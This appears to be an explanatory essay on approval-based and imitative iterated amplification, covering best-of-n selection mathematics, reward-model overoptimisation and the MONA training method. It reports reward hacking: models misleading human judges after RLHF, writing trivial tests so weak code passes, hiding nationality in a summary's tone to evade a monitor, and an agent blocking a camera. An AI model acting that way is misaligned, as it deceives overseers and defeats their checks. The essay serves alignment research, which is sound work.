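William Saunders (William_S), who wrote the 2019 post on reinforcement learning in iterated amplification, thought that approval-based amplification could be outer aligned too. Dai reported this from an email discussion with Saunders, Christiano and Hubinger, and presumed that Christiano agreed. But Saunders said he had not yet given the fuller argument he had promised.

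Saunders had sketched one possibility in the comments on his own post. The overseer could spend more effort on each answer as M tries more of them. If every misleading answer stops fooling the overseer once it has enough computing power, the overseer might never accept one, however long M searches. Saunders presented this as a hope that still needed working out, and he does not appear to have published the fuller argument.

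Christiano's work on *universality* comes closer to providing one. *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define what it means for a question-answering system to be better informed than any particular simpler computation. Suppose the overseer is better informed than M in this sense, and M chooses one transit design over another because the overseer would rate it higher. The overseer must then believe the chosen design is better. Since we trust the overseer's judgement over M's and our own, we should believe it too, so M has made the right choice.

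If the overseer knows everything relevant that M knows, this answers much of Hubinger's worry, but that still has to be shown. Christiano wrote that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH has this property. For approval training, even HCH having it might not be enough, because the overseer at each round is a human helped by approval-maximising models rather than by other humans.

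*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a similar standard for the overseer but does not show that approval training would meet it. It aims for a training signal as good as a human could give if they understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect without limit. It proposes having AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. It also warns that people may be systematically biased even about fairly simple questions, so breaking a judgement into easy parts may not be enough.

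Even a proof that approval-based amplification is outer aligned at optimum would not show that training can reach that optimum. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) makes this criticism of *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to judge directly. It argues that existing theory ignores how to ensure that a model learns the correct function. Similarly, the equation M = Amp(M) does not show whether training can produce a model that satisfies it.

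## Does imitation avoid searching for the highest-scoring answer?

Imitation avoids searching for the highest-scoring answer only if the overseer also avoids it. A perfect imitator gives whatever answer the overseer gives, and the imitation objective allows the overseer to try a thousand answers and give the one it likes best. In his February 2019 post, Saunders used this to argue that imitation and approval training would arrive at the same answer with unlimited computation.

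### Two updates with the same limit

In Saunders's notation, M1 is the current model and M2 is the amplified system built from copies of it. Y is a question and D is the set of possible answers. The target is X*, the answer in D that M2 rates highest when asked "How good is answer X to Y?" D can be small, like the moves available in an Atari game, large, like all answers under 100 characters, or infinite, as when the question asks for the probability of an event.

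His imitation update starts with M1's answer, samples others from D, labels the answer M2 rates highest X*, and adjusts M1's weights along the gradient of p(X*). His approval update, which is REINFORCE without a baseline, samples X from M1 and multiplies the gradient of log p(X) by M2's rating.

With enough samples, the imitation update finds the top-rated answer and M1 learns to give it. The approval update leads to the same answer. Saunders concluded that approval training doesn't let amplification do a different class of tasks, or do tasks in a radically different way.

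Much here depends on the assumption of unlimited computation. There are more than 10¹⁴¹ strings of under 100 letters and spaces, so nobody will find a good transit plan by sampling them at random. A practical search has to draw its candidates from a more promising source, such as the overseer's own drafts, and the result then depends on those drafts. If D is infinite, there may be no best answer, for example when the overseer always slightly prefers a longer report.

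### Copying the overseer's restraint

In a comment on Saunders's post, Wei Dai questioned why an imitator should look for X*, the top-rated answer. M2 might miss X* because the people running it limit its search, worried about what a longer one might turn up. Dai asked whether a faithful copy of M2 shouldn't then miss X* too. Shah agreed with Dai that both updates sounded like approval training, and Hubinger later put both in his approval-based category.

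They objected to where the search happens, and they were right about the update as Saunders had written it. In that update, the training algorithm does the searching. It draws samples and keeps the highest-scoring one, regardless of what the human in M2 would have done. By contrast, if the human would have stopped after three drafts, a true imitator learns to give the best of three.

Saunders replied that he had in mind a human who may do anything, so an exhaustive search is available to the imitated human by default. He also described how to go the other way: give a reward of 1 to whatever the overseer actually answered and 0 to everything else, and approval training will imitate. (As with scoring closeness to the human's own answer, this is exact only if the overseer always gives the same answer.)

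Hubinger's complexity proofs support this weaker version of the claim. In his *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), a training method can reach a class of problems if, for each problem, the human has some strategy that makes every optimal model solve it. By that standard, the exponential-time result in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* covers rating every answer up to a given length and keeping the best, as long as a fixed procedure can rate each answer in at most exponentially many steps. So a tree of people can carry out the search, and a perfect imitator of that tree would return the top-rated answer.

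The proof for approval goes in the opposite direction, using closeness scores to reproduce imitation. Both proofs rely on a specially chosen strategy for the human. They show that either method can reproduce the other, but not that it would if people were given ordinary instructions.

### A perfect copy of an overseer that writes 1,000 drafts

Suppose the overseer drafts 1,000 answers to each question, rates them all and gives M only the best one to train on. M learns to produce such answers without writing any drafts. Even if M imitates the overseer perfectly, its answers can be very unlike a typical draft.

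We can measure how unlike with the KL divergence, which here is the average, over M's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under M than in a single draft. Let u be the fraction of drafts that an answer beats. For a single draft, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n drafts has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹. If no two answers tie, this is also the factor by which selection has raised the answer's probability. The average of ln u among winners is −1/n, so:

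*KL = average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n − (n − 1)/n*

For n = 1,000 this gives 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats. Since e^5.9 is roughly 370, M's answers are typically hundreds of times more probable than they would be in a single draft. The imitation loss does not reflect this, because M's distance from the overseer is zero.

The divergence is at most 5.9 nats, and ties or repeated answers make it smaller. In the earlier transit example, the overseer writes the unusual answer C once in a thousand attempts and rates it above A and B. With 1,000 drafts, C has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, and the overseer picks it if it does. Otherwise the overseer picks A. The divergence here is about 3.8 nats.

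| Drafts per answer | Maximum KL from one draft (nats) | How often a perfect copy gives C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | over 99.99% |

With one draft, the copy behaves as an imitator should, but with 10,000 it is almost indistinguishable from the approval-trained model, which always gives C. This is Saunders's convergence, and it occurs without any approval training of M. Copying a searcher also reproduces the selection pressure of its search, whether C is a brilliant idea or a persuasive mistake. When Dai asked whether long approval training would eventually find an answer that exploits M2, Saunders agreed that it would and thought imitation had the same problem.

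### How limited is a limited search?

A modest search is still much safer than an exhaustive one. If an answer has probability p of appearing in a single draft, a search over 1,000 drafts returns it with probability at most 1,000p. A disastrous answer that the overseer would write once in a billion attempts is therefore returned at most once in a million searches. An exhaustive search has no such limit, because it returns the top-rated string however unlikely anyone was to write it.

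Dai wondered about replacing maximisation with *quantilization*, which means picking at random from some top fraction of the drafts. Picking from the top 0.1% raises the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 1,000, the same limit as taking the best of 1,000 drafts. Its divergence from a single draft is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, which is no smaller than the divergence for the best of 1,000. The protection comes from the size of the fraction and the quality of the drafts, and Dai's brief suggestion specified neither.

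Search is also hard to limit, because selection compounds across training rounds. Suppose the instructions allow ten drafts per question and the ratings stay the same throughout training. After one round, M gives the best of ten. In the next round, the human draws ten drafts from M, each already the best of ten, so the winner is the best of 100. The winner is the best of 1,000 after three rounds and the best of a million after six, even though the human still draws only ten drafts per question.

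The same thing can happen within one tree. If each person compares two answers from the people below and passes the better one up, ten levels select the best of 1,024 answers, though nobody sees more than two. So limiting each person's work isn't enough, and the limit would have to cover the whole tree and all the earlier rounds of training. Saunders said somebody still needed to work out what a "safe limited search" looks like, and nobody in the exchange later specified one.

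### Forbidding the search

Hubinger would rather deal with the problem through instructions, like his ban on running arbitrary programs. Saunders replied that the instructions would also have to forbid searching through strings of text for the one that gets the most approval, and similar things. He thought imitation belongs in the same class as approval training unless the instructions include such restrictions, and he expected Hubinger to agree. The restrictions would make imitation a different method, but Saunders warned that writing them without crippling the system could take significant further alignment work.

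Avoiding search could make a system much less capable. Hubinger notes that imitative amplification won't be competitive if hard tasks require flashes of insight that a tree of humans cannot reproduce. Search is an obvious substitute for insight, since people who can't come up with a good design may still recognise one among a thousand candidates.

A year earlier, Saunders had described a related difficulty in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). It concerned a safeguard against manipulation that lets each human see only short messages. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe, which allows about ten words of ordinary English. But people know many things that they can use only when they see a whole task. For example, someone who sees a sentence in fragments will translate it badly. Saunders suggested that the system might recover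 the lost performance by searching over a space of solutions. If so, the safeguard would make the tree more dependent on search, and a ban on search would reduce its performance more.

Developers can also restrict approval training. Saunders proposed automated checks that discard any answer outside a defined safe class. For instance, in a debate between two AI systems before a human judge, each move might have to come from a library of strings that people wrote in advance, or be a single quotation from a human text. He also hoped for a sceptical judge who quickly throws out anything they don't understand, backed by a model of that judge that throws out anything unlike its training data. He had no detailed account of how this would work and said it might fail in some obvious way.

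Either variant can be used with or without these restrictions. A model that maximises approval among three transit plans that engineers have already vetted is probably safer than a perfect copy of someone who searched a million arbitrary plans. Saunders's equivalence holds only for an overseer that searches without limit. The safety advantage that Hubinger claims for imitation therefore depends on the overseer limiting its search, since imitation can only preserve limits that the overseer already has.

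Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, became less convinced by imitative amplification for a similar reason. In *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, he considers Eliezer Yudkowsky's formulation of the idea that trustworthy imitation of human behaviour would prevent many disasters, because those disasters would involve behaviour unlike a human's. Ngo still finds this somewhat compelling, but less so since realising that the line between imitation and reinforcement learning is blurrier than he had thought. The 1,000-draft overseer illustrates this well, because a human chose every answer that M copies but would normally have written few of them.

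Saunders still thought imitation seemed safer overall. He would use it for problems that people can solve by splitting them up, without any search, and use approval only where necessary. People might be able to estimate the construction cost of a transit line this way, since they can look up comparable projects and adjust for the differences, but they might not be able to invent a new kind of network this way.

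He worried that many problems would be of the second sort, including how to split up questions. He was not sure how a system that only imitates could find better ways to split them than people already use, unless it searched for ones the overseer approves of. Ngo likewise thinks that the main work is describing how to decompose tasks, and that researchers have made little progress on it.

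## How can a model trained on approval exploit its overseer?

No overseer judges every answer correctly, so some answers score higher than they deserve. Training on approval makes the model more likely to give those answers, just as it does with good ones, and more of them turn up as training continues.

### How an overrated answer spreads

Suppose M writes thousands of recommendations about the two transit designs, and the overseer scores each one. One recommendation leaves out the cost of moving a water main. The overseer doesn't notice, and gives it 0.95 when it deserves 0.40. The update depends only on the 0.95, so M becomes more likely to leave out awkward costs. The next batch contains more recommendations like this, which also score well and strengthen the tendency, even if M has no goal of misleading anyone.

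Training reinforces only consistent mistakes in this way. If the overseer is sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh about the same answer, the errors cancel out over many updates, but if it overlooks the water main every time, training keeps rewarding the misleading answer. Scoring each answer only on its immediate merits doesn't prevent this, because the misleading answer earns its score immediately.

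Wei Dai raised this problem for amplification in a comment on William_S's 2019 post. Dai supposed that the overseer has some weakness, such as vulnerability to *adversarial examples*, inputs that cause a model to make bad mistakes. If training continues for long enough, the model should eventually sample an answer that exploits the weakness. The update makes that answer more likely, and eventually the model gives it most of the time. Dai asked whether the plan was to make sure that the overseer had no such weaknesses and, if so, how.

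This could happen fairly soon, since a misleading answer that turns up once in a million samples will almost certainly appear in a run of five million. Rewarding that answer also makes similar answers more likely, because a neural network uses the same weights for all its answers. A misleading style can therefore spread even if M never writes the same text twice. If M instead learned about each answer separately, one appearance would not make such a rare answer common.

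### How much of a high score is quality?

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error. Quality and error each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M samples 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws is 3.24 on average, so the highest score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. To find out how much of this is quality, we can use a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive for normally distributed quality and error. With both means at zero, it is:

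*expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)*

Here the two variances are equal, so only half of the score, about 2.3, is quality.

| Answers sampled | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Quality of the truly best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

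The overseer thinks the winner is twice as good as it is. Still, the winner is much better than a typical answer, which has quality 0, and it keeps improving as M samples more answers. With a noisier overseer, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, the highest-rated of 1,000 answers would have a quality of only about 1.0, but sampling more would still help. If all errors were like this, approval training would be disappointing but would not make answers worse.

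The result is very different if the errors have a *heavy tail*, which means that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. For example, suppose this chance is 1/(2x²), and large negative errors are just as likely. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers then typically scores about 27, but its average quality is only about 0.12. With a million answers, the typical score rises to about 850 and the average quality falls to 0.004. M is then selecting the answer with the largest positive error, and its quality is on average about the same as that of an answer picked at random.

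*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. If we select only answers that score above a threshold and keep raising it, sufficiently heavy-tailed errors bring the average quality of the selected answers back down to that of an unselected answer. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the average quality grows without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

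They also prove that a model can exploit heavy-tailed errors while hardly changing its behaviour. Suppose a model with the errors above starts giving answers with errors over 1,000 in one case out of 200, but otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 10, though its answers are no better. The KL divergence from the original model is only 0.04 nats, compared with 5.9 for the best of 1,000, so a penalty on divergence would hardly increase.

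Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two real reward models. They tested random strings and ordinary text from a chat model, and also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. This is somewhat reassuring, but they could search only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

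Light tails are also not enough if the size of the error depends on quality. In one of their examples, quality is standard normal, and the overseer judges every answer perfectly unless its quality is between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. Almost all of the very highest scores then go to these middling answers, because a large error on one of them is much more common than an extremely good answer. An overseer could easily be like this if it recognised excellent and terrible transit plans but often misjudged the rest.

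Restricting scores to between 0 and 1 rules out extreme errors, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. But training would still select a worthless plan with a score of 1 over a good plan with a score of 0.9.

### When the judge cannot see how an answer was made

Christiano's plagiarism example shows how a model might exploit even a much smarter overseer. Suppose we ask the model for an original picture, and it copies an existing one with some changes. The model needs to look at only one picture to do this, but the overseer would have to compare the result with every picture the model might have copied to be sure that it is original. The overseer may therefore give the copy a high score.

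The model has an advantage over the judge because it ran the computation that produced the picture. That computation contains evidence about whether the picture is original, which the judge may not have. As in Christiano's work on universality, we can trust a score if the judge is better informed than the model, but a judge that is smarter in general may still know less than the model about a particular answer.

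In a transit plan, M could similarly take the cost estimates from one obscure project in another city and change the numbers slightly. An overseer made of a human and many copies of M might check hundreds of projects without finding the source.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats this as a general problem. When people cannot fully understand what an AI system does, their feedback rewards what they believe it did, possibly at the expense of what they value. The paper proposes modelling those beliefs to interpret the feedback correctly, but concedes that we cannot model them precisely because we lack a full list of the features people pay attention to.

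Imitation has the same problem if it relies on a discriminator, a second model trained to tell the overseer's answers from M's. If the overseer always draws original pictures, M should get a low reward for copying. But the discriminator can't easily recognise a copy either, so M may get as much reward for copying as for drawing something new. Christiano thinks this case is even harder to fix. We could show an ordinary judge how M produced the picture, but showing the discriminator M's internal computation would reveal that the picture came from M, which the discriminator is supposed to work out for itself.

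Supervised imitation avoids this form of the problem. M is trained to assign a high probability to the picture the overseer drew, so nobody has to judge whether M's own picture is original. A model that had only learned to copy existing pictures would do badly at this.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

To measure how quality changes as training raises the score, researchers need a standard that the training does not use. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's preferences from about 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the proxy models and checked how the gold model scored them.

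The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one, and let R be the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were:

*Picking the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)*

*Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)*

The constant α determines how fast quality improves at first, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain disappears at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at about 37% of the distance at which the gain disappears. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

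Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality cannot explain the fall, because with such errors quality should keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were better in the training data, the proxy might keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues similarly suspect that error and quality are not independent in practice.

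Larger proxies and more comparisons made the problem less severe, but the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derive a formula in which the achievable gain grows roughly as:

*√(the smaller of log M and K)*

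In this formula only, M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. If the number of comparisons limits the gain, doubling the gain means raising that number to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. The data fitted the square root of log M very well, although log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxies. Since an amplified overseer's comparisons take a lot of work to produce, this makes it hard to fix a reward model's errors just by collecting more data.

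Both experiments treat the gold model's evaluations as correct. They therefore show what happens when a reward model predicts the overseer imperfectly, but not when the overseer is wrong.

### Can approval training mislead people?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models with about 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They knew which answers and programs were correct because several people without time limits had agreed on the answers to the passage questions, and the programs had a full set of tests.

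Training rewarded the models using approximations of human judgment rather than correctness itself. For the passages, one reward model imitated people's evaluations of answers to such questions, and another had learned from chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, the reward came from a few simple tests chosen to resemble how people check code. Afterwards, 35 people judged answers about the passages and had 3 minutes for each, while 10 students judged programs and had 10 minutes for each. They did not know whether an answer or program came from before or after training.

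| | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that judges accepted, before → after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the judges did worse than chance. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the later questions were not simply harder. The judges did not become lazier either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests after the model was trained.

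Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The main limitation for approval-based amplification is that the judges had no AI help and little time. An amplified overseer is supposed to do better, but it is unclear how much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that it is hard to give human judges useful help from an AI system they know is usually but not always right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people checked facts, including nine that tested different kinds of AI assistance. Neither study trained a model against the assisted judges, so they can't show whether such judges would stay reliable once a model had learned what they approve of.

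### Can the overseer keep up?

Amplification is meant to address Dai's problem by improving the overseer along with the model. In ordinary training, the reward model stays fixed while the language model it scores becomes more capable.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of a simpler version, in which developers retrain the reward model on fresh judgements after each round. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd log k. Going from one round to four therefore helps as much as going from four to 16. Retraining also doesn't reduce the part of the problem that α captures, which includes ordinary noise.

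Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tried this for four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, especially when they kept the comparisons from all earlier rounds. For most methods the gains faded after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method. Restarting the language model from its original weights each round was safest. Models that carried on from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. This matters for amplification because M normally carries on from one round to the next.

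An overseer that changes with the model can also pick up the model's mistakes. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had a model solve school mathematics problems and then used its latest weights to judge whether the solutions were correct. The model's accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained on the true answers. But when training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Adding three other models as judges did not prevent the collapse. Showing the judge the true answers to some of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the judge was given 10% of the answers and declined slightly when it was given 1%.

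This judge was a single copy of the model, not a human with several copies, so the experiment does not test amplification itself. It does show that an overseer can improve as fast as the model and its judgments can still become inaccurate. The result with a small share of known answers is encouraging, but the method would be hard to use on questions that nobody can answer reliably, which is where amplification matters most.

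A judge with a helper that looks for flaws is a closer match to amplification. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests this in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). One model answers questions, a second criticises the answers, and a weaker language model judges between them. The first model quickly learned to exploit the judge when there was no critic, but with one the judge stayed reliable throughout training, and the best accuracy closed 45% of the performance gap. A weaker judge failed sooner, but an extra round of debate made up for this. The critic could also learn to exploit the judge, so the experimenters had to limit the length of its criticisms. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but made it harder for the critic to explain its criticisms.

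### More scrutiny, more rejections and better explanations

Saunders gave Dai two further replies. The first, mentioned earlier, was a hope that M2 might never accept a misleading answer if it examines each new one more thoroughly as the number of samples grows. In the simple model of quality plus error, averaging four independent assessments would cut the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.5, and the quality of the top-rated of 1,000 answers would rise from 2.3 to 2.9. But extra effort doesn't help if every assessment contains the same mistake, which is probably why the additional judges failed in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment.

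*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that score an answer immediately with judges that reason first. All of them learned from the same gold-standard judge, a model with about 120 billion parameters. Every model trained against an immediate judge ended up scoring high with that judge and low with the gold standard. Larger judges only delayed this. Training against a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters did lead to high gold-standard scores, even though that judge agreed with the gold standard slightly less often than an immediate judge with 14 billion. Ordinary tests of the judges would therefore not have predicted the difference in results.

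This apparent success for scrutiny came from the model learning to fool the gold-standard judge too, which it did consistently in the 100 or so examples the researchers inspected. They rewrote that judge's instructions several times, but this did not fix the problem. A small model trained in this way even won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark, whose judge was a different model it had never trained against. Its gold-standard scores had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then increased sharply, so a developer who stopped early might have seen nothing wrong.

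Exploits do not always carry over to other judges. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), answers that exploited a 3-billion-parameter judge all worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model not used in training. A stronger judge can therefore catch some exploits that a weaker one misses, but Liu and colleagues' results show that developers cannot rely on this.

An overseer can also adapt its scrutiny to what the model is doing. Guerreiro (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for counselling and creative writing. A language model regularly checked their answers for bad behaviour that the reward model seemed to encourage, and wrote penalties for it. Without the penalties, this behaviour spread to most answers, and performance on outside benchmarks eventually fell while the reward kept rising. With them,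 training could run for longer and gave better results. The penalties still helped after Guerreiro retrained the reward model on the behaviour the language model had found. But the method can only penalise problems the language model notices, so it does not give the guarantee Saunders hoped for.

Saunders's second reply was that M2 could avoid accepting bad answers by rejecting many that are probably good. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is excellent and one in 10,000 is a persuasive mistake. A strict overseer that rejects 90% of the excellent answers and 99.9% of the mistakes would raise the ratio of excellent answers to mistakes from 10:1 to 1,000:1. But long training could still find the few mistakes that get through, and M would learn to prefer them if they scored highest. The overseer would also reject most of the unusual ideas that make approval training attractive. Saunders said both replies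 had "IOU status", so they were promises of solutions.

Christiano proposes to address the plagiarism problem by letting the judge see how M produced its answer. This is easy if M looked up a particular picture while drawing, because the judge can look at the same picture. It is much harder if M memorised the picture in its weights during training. M might then also have to learn to explain its answers, for instance by pointing out which training pictures most resemble its own. Christiano hopes that this would also protect against manipulation, since a judge who knows that M chose an answer to exploit a particular bias can correct for that bias.

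But a truthful explanation will sometimes lower M's score. If M admits that it copied the picture, or that its cost estimates come from a single project in another city, the overseer will approve of the answer less. Training M for approval therefore works against training it to explain itself honestly. Christiano concluded that doing both would require a new approach, so this reply also depends on work that has not yet been done.

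## Does approving each step in advance make approval training safer?

A model can get a high score in a single step by writing a misleading transit plan. If it takes many actions in a row, it can also use early actions to influence how the overseer judges later ones. For example, if M is managing the construction of a transit line, it could hire a contractor who writes flattering progress reports, then get high ratings when the reports come in.

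Whether training encourages this depends on when the overseer gives its approval. Under *approval after the fact*, the overseer waits to see the effects, then gives a score that rewards all the actions that led to them. M is then rewarded for hiring the flattering contractor. Under *approval in advance*, the overseer rates the decision when M proposes it, and no later score counts towards that decision, so M gains from it only if the overseer thought it was a good idea at the time.

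### Letting the present human judge the plan

In 2014, Christiano proposed a version of approval in advance called *approval-directed agents*. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano expected this to fail less severely than giving an agent a goal. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent will act carelessly, but it has no goal that would give it a reason to hide the problem. However, an action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker judge limits the quality of the decisions.

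*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) relates the idea to *wireheading*, in which a system raises its reward by interfering with whatever supplies it. A standard reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the reward it predicts it will get, so it has an incentive to do this. Developers can remove the incentive by having the agent judge plans with its current utility function, which measures how good an outcome is. A plan to rewrite the function will usually score badly by its current version. But if the function measures how much a human likes the result, the agent can still manipulate the human. Demski calls this the "hard problem of wireheading".

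Approval-directed agents apply the same idea to the human supervisor. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, gives the example of a plan to brainwash the supervisor. An agent that maximises the supervisor's future rating might favour this plan, since a brainwashed supervisor would rate the result very highly. An approval-directed agent judges the plan by what the supervisor thinks of it now, before any brainwashing, so the plan gets a low score.

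### The two objectives

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned approval in advance into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". For a single action, the two kinds of training maximise the following:

*Ordinary reinforcement learning: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

*MONA: r₁ + approval₁*

r₁ is the immediate reward for the action, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for later actions, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives distant rewards less weight. Approval₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

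A model trained with MONA can still carry out long plans. In a companion post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain that the foresight comes from the overseer's ratings rather than from the optimisation. Training therefore rewards a step towards a distant goal only if the overseer could see why the step was useful.

For example, suppose that M has to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. First it writes tests for the program, and then it writes the program, which earns a reward for each test it passes. M can write thorough tests, or narrow ones in which every list is already in order. A program that returns the list unchanged passes all the narrow tests. The overseer notices that the narrow tests are a little less useful but not how M could exploit them, and M is still a poor programmer. The scores might then be:

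| | Thorough tests | Narrow tests |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's rating of the tests | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Share of the tests that M's program passes | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary reinforcement learning (γ = 1) | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.8 | 0.6 |

If M starts by writing each kind of test half the time, narrow tests earn 0.05 more reward than average under ordinary reinforcement learning, so M writes more of them. Under MONA they earn 0.1 less than average, so M writes fewer. The overseer gives the same scores in both cases and never detects the exploit.

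A discount factor γ would be a less reliable fix. In this example, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the thorough tests only if γ is below two thirds, and developers who don't know about the exploit can't know how low to set γ.

Basic approval-based amplification is already myopic, since each answer gets one score, but the choice between myopic and non-myopic training also comes up inside the overseer, where copies of M help H judge answers. If training passed a transit plan's score back to those copies, they would learn to call the plan's cost estimate realistic whenever that raised the score. Rating each subanswer separately removes this incentive.

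### Same rewards, different behaviour

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards within each setting and differed only in whether later rewards also counted towards earlier actions.

The first setting was similar to the sorting example. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. Another copy of Gemini rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

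After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning often wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested one list that was already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests. This pattern held across ten runs of each method.

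In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

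The MONA models scored about 0.4. The ordinary models scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, the applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the teacher was Welsh, which in this data meant "accept", the summary called this a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, the summary warned that the applicant had very little disposable income. Changing nationalities this way greatly reduced the ordinary models' scores but did not affect the MONA models.

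In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead. This suggests that the monitor didn't teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers think the model used tone because it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitored the hole and ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent could get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. When trained with MONA's short horizon, the agent did the intended task. It became more likely to block the camera as the researchers let it optimise over more steps.

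One experiment also started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA removed this behavior. So MONA can work even when the agent has already learned the exploit.

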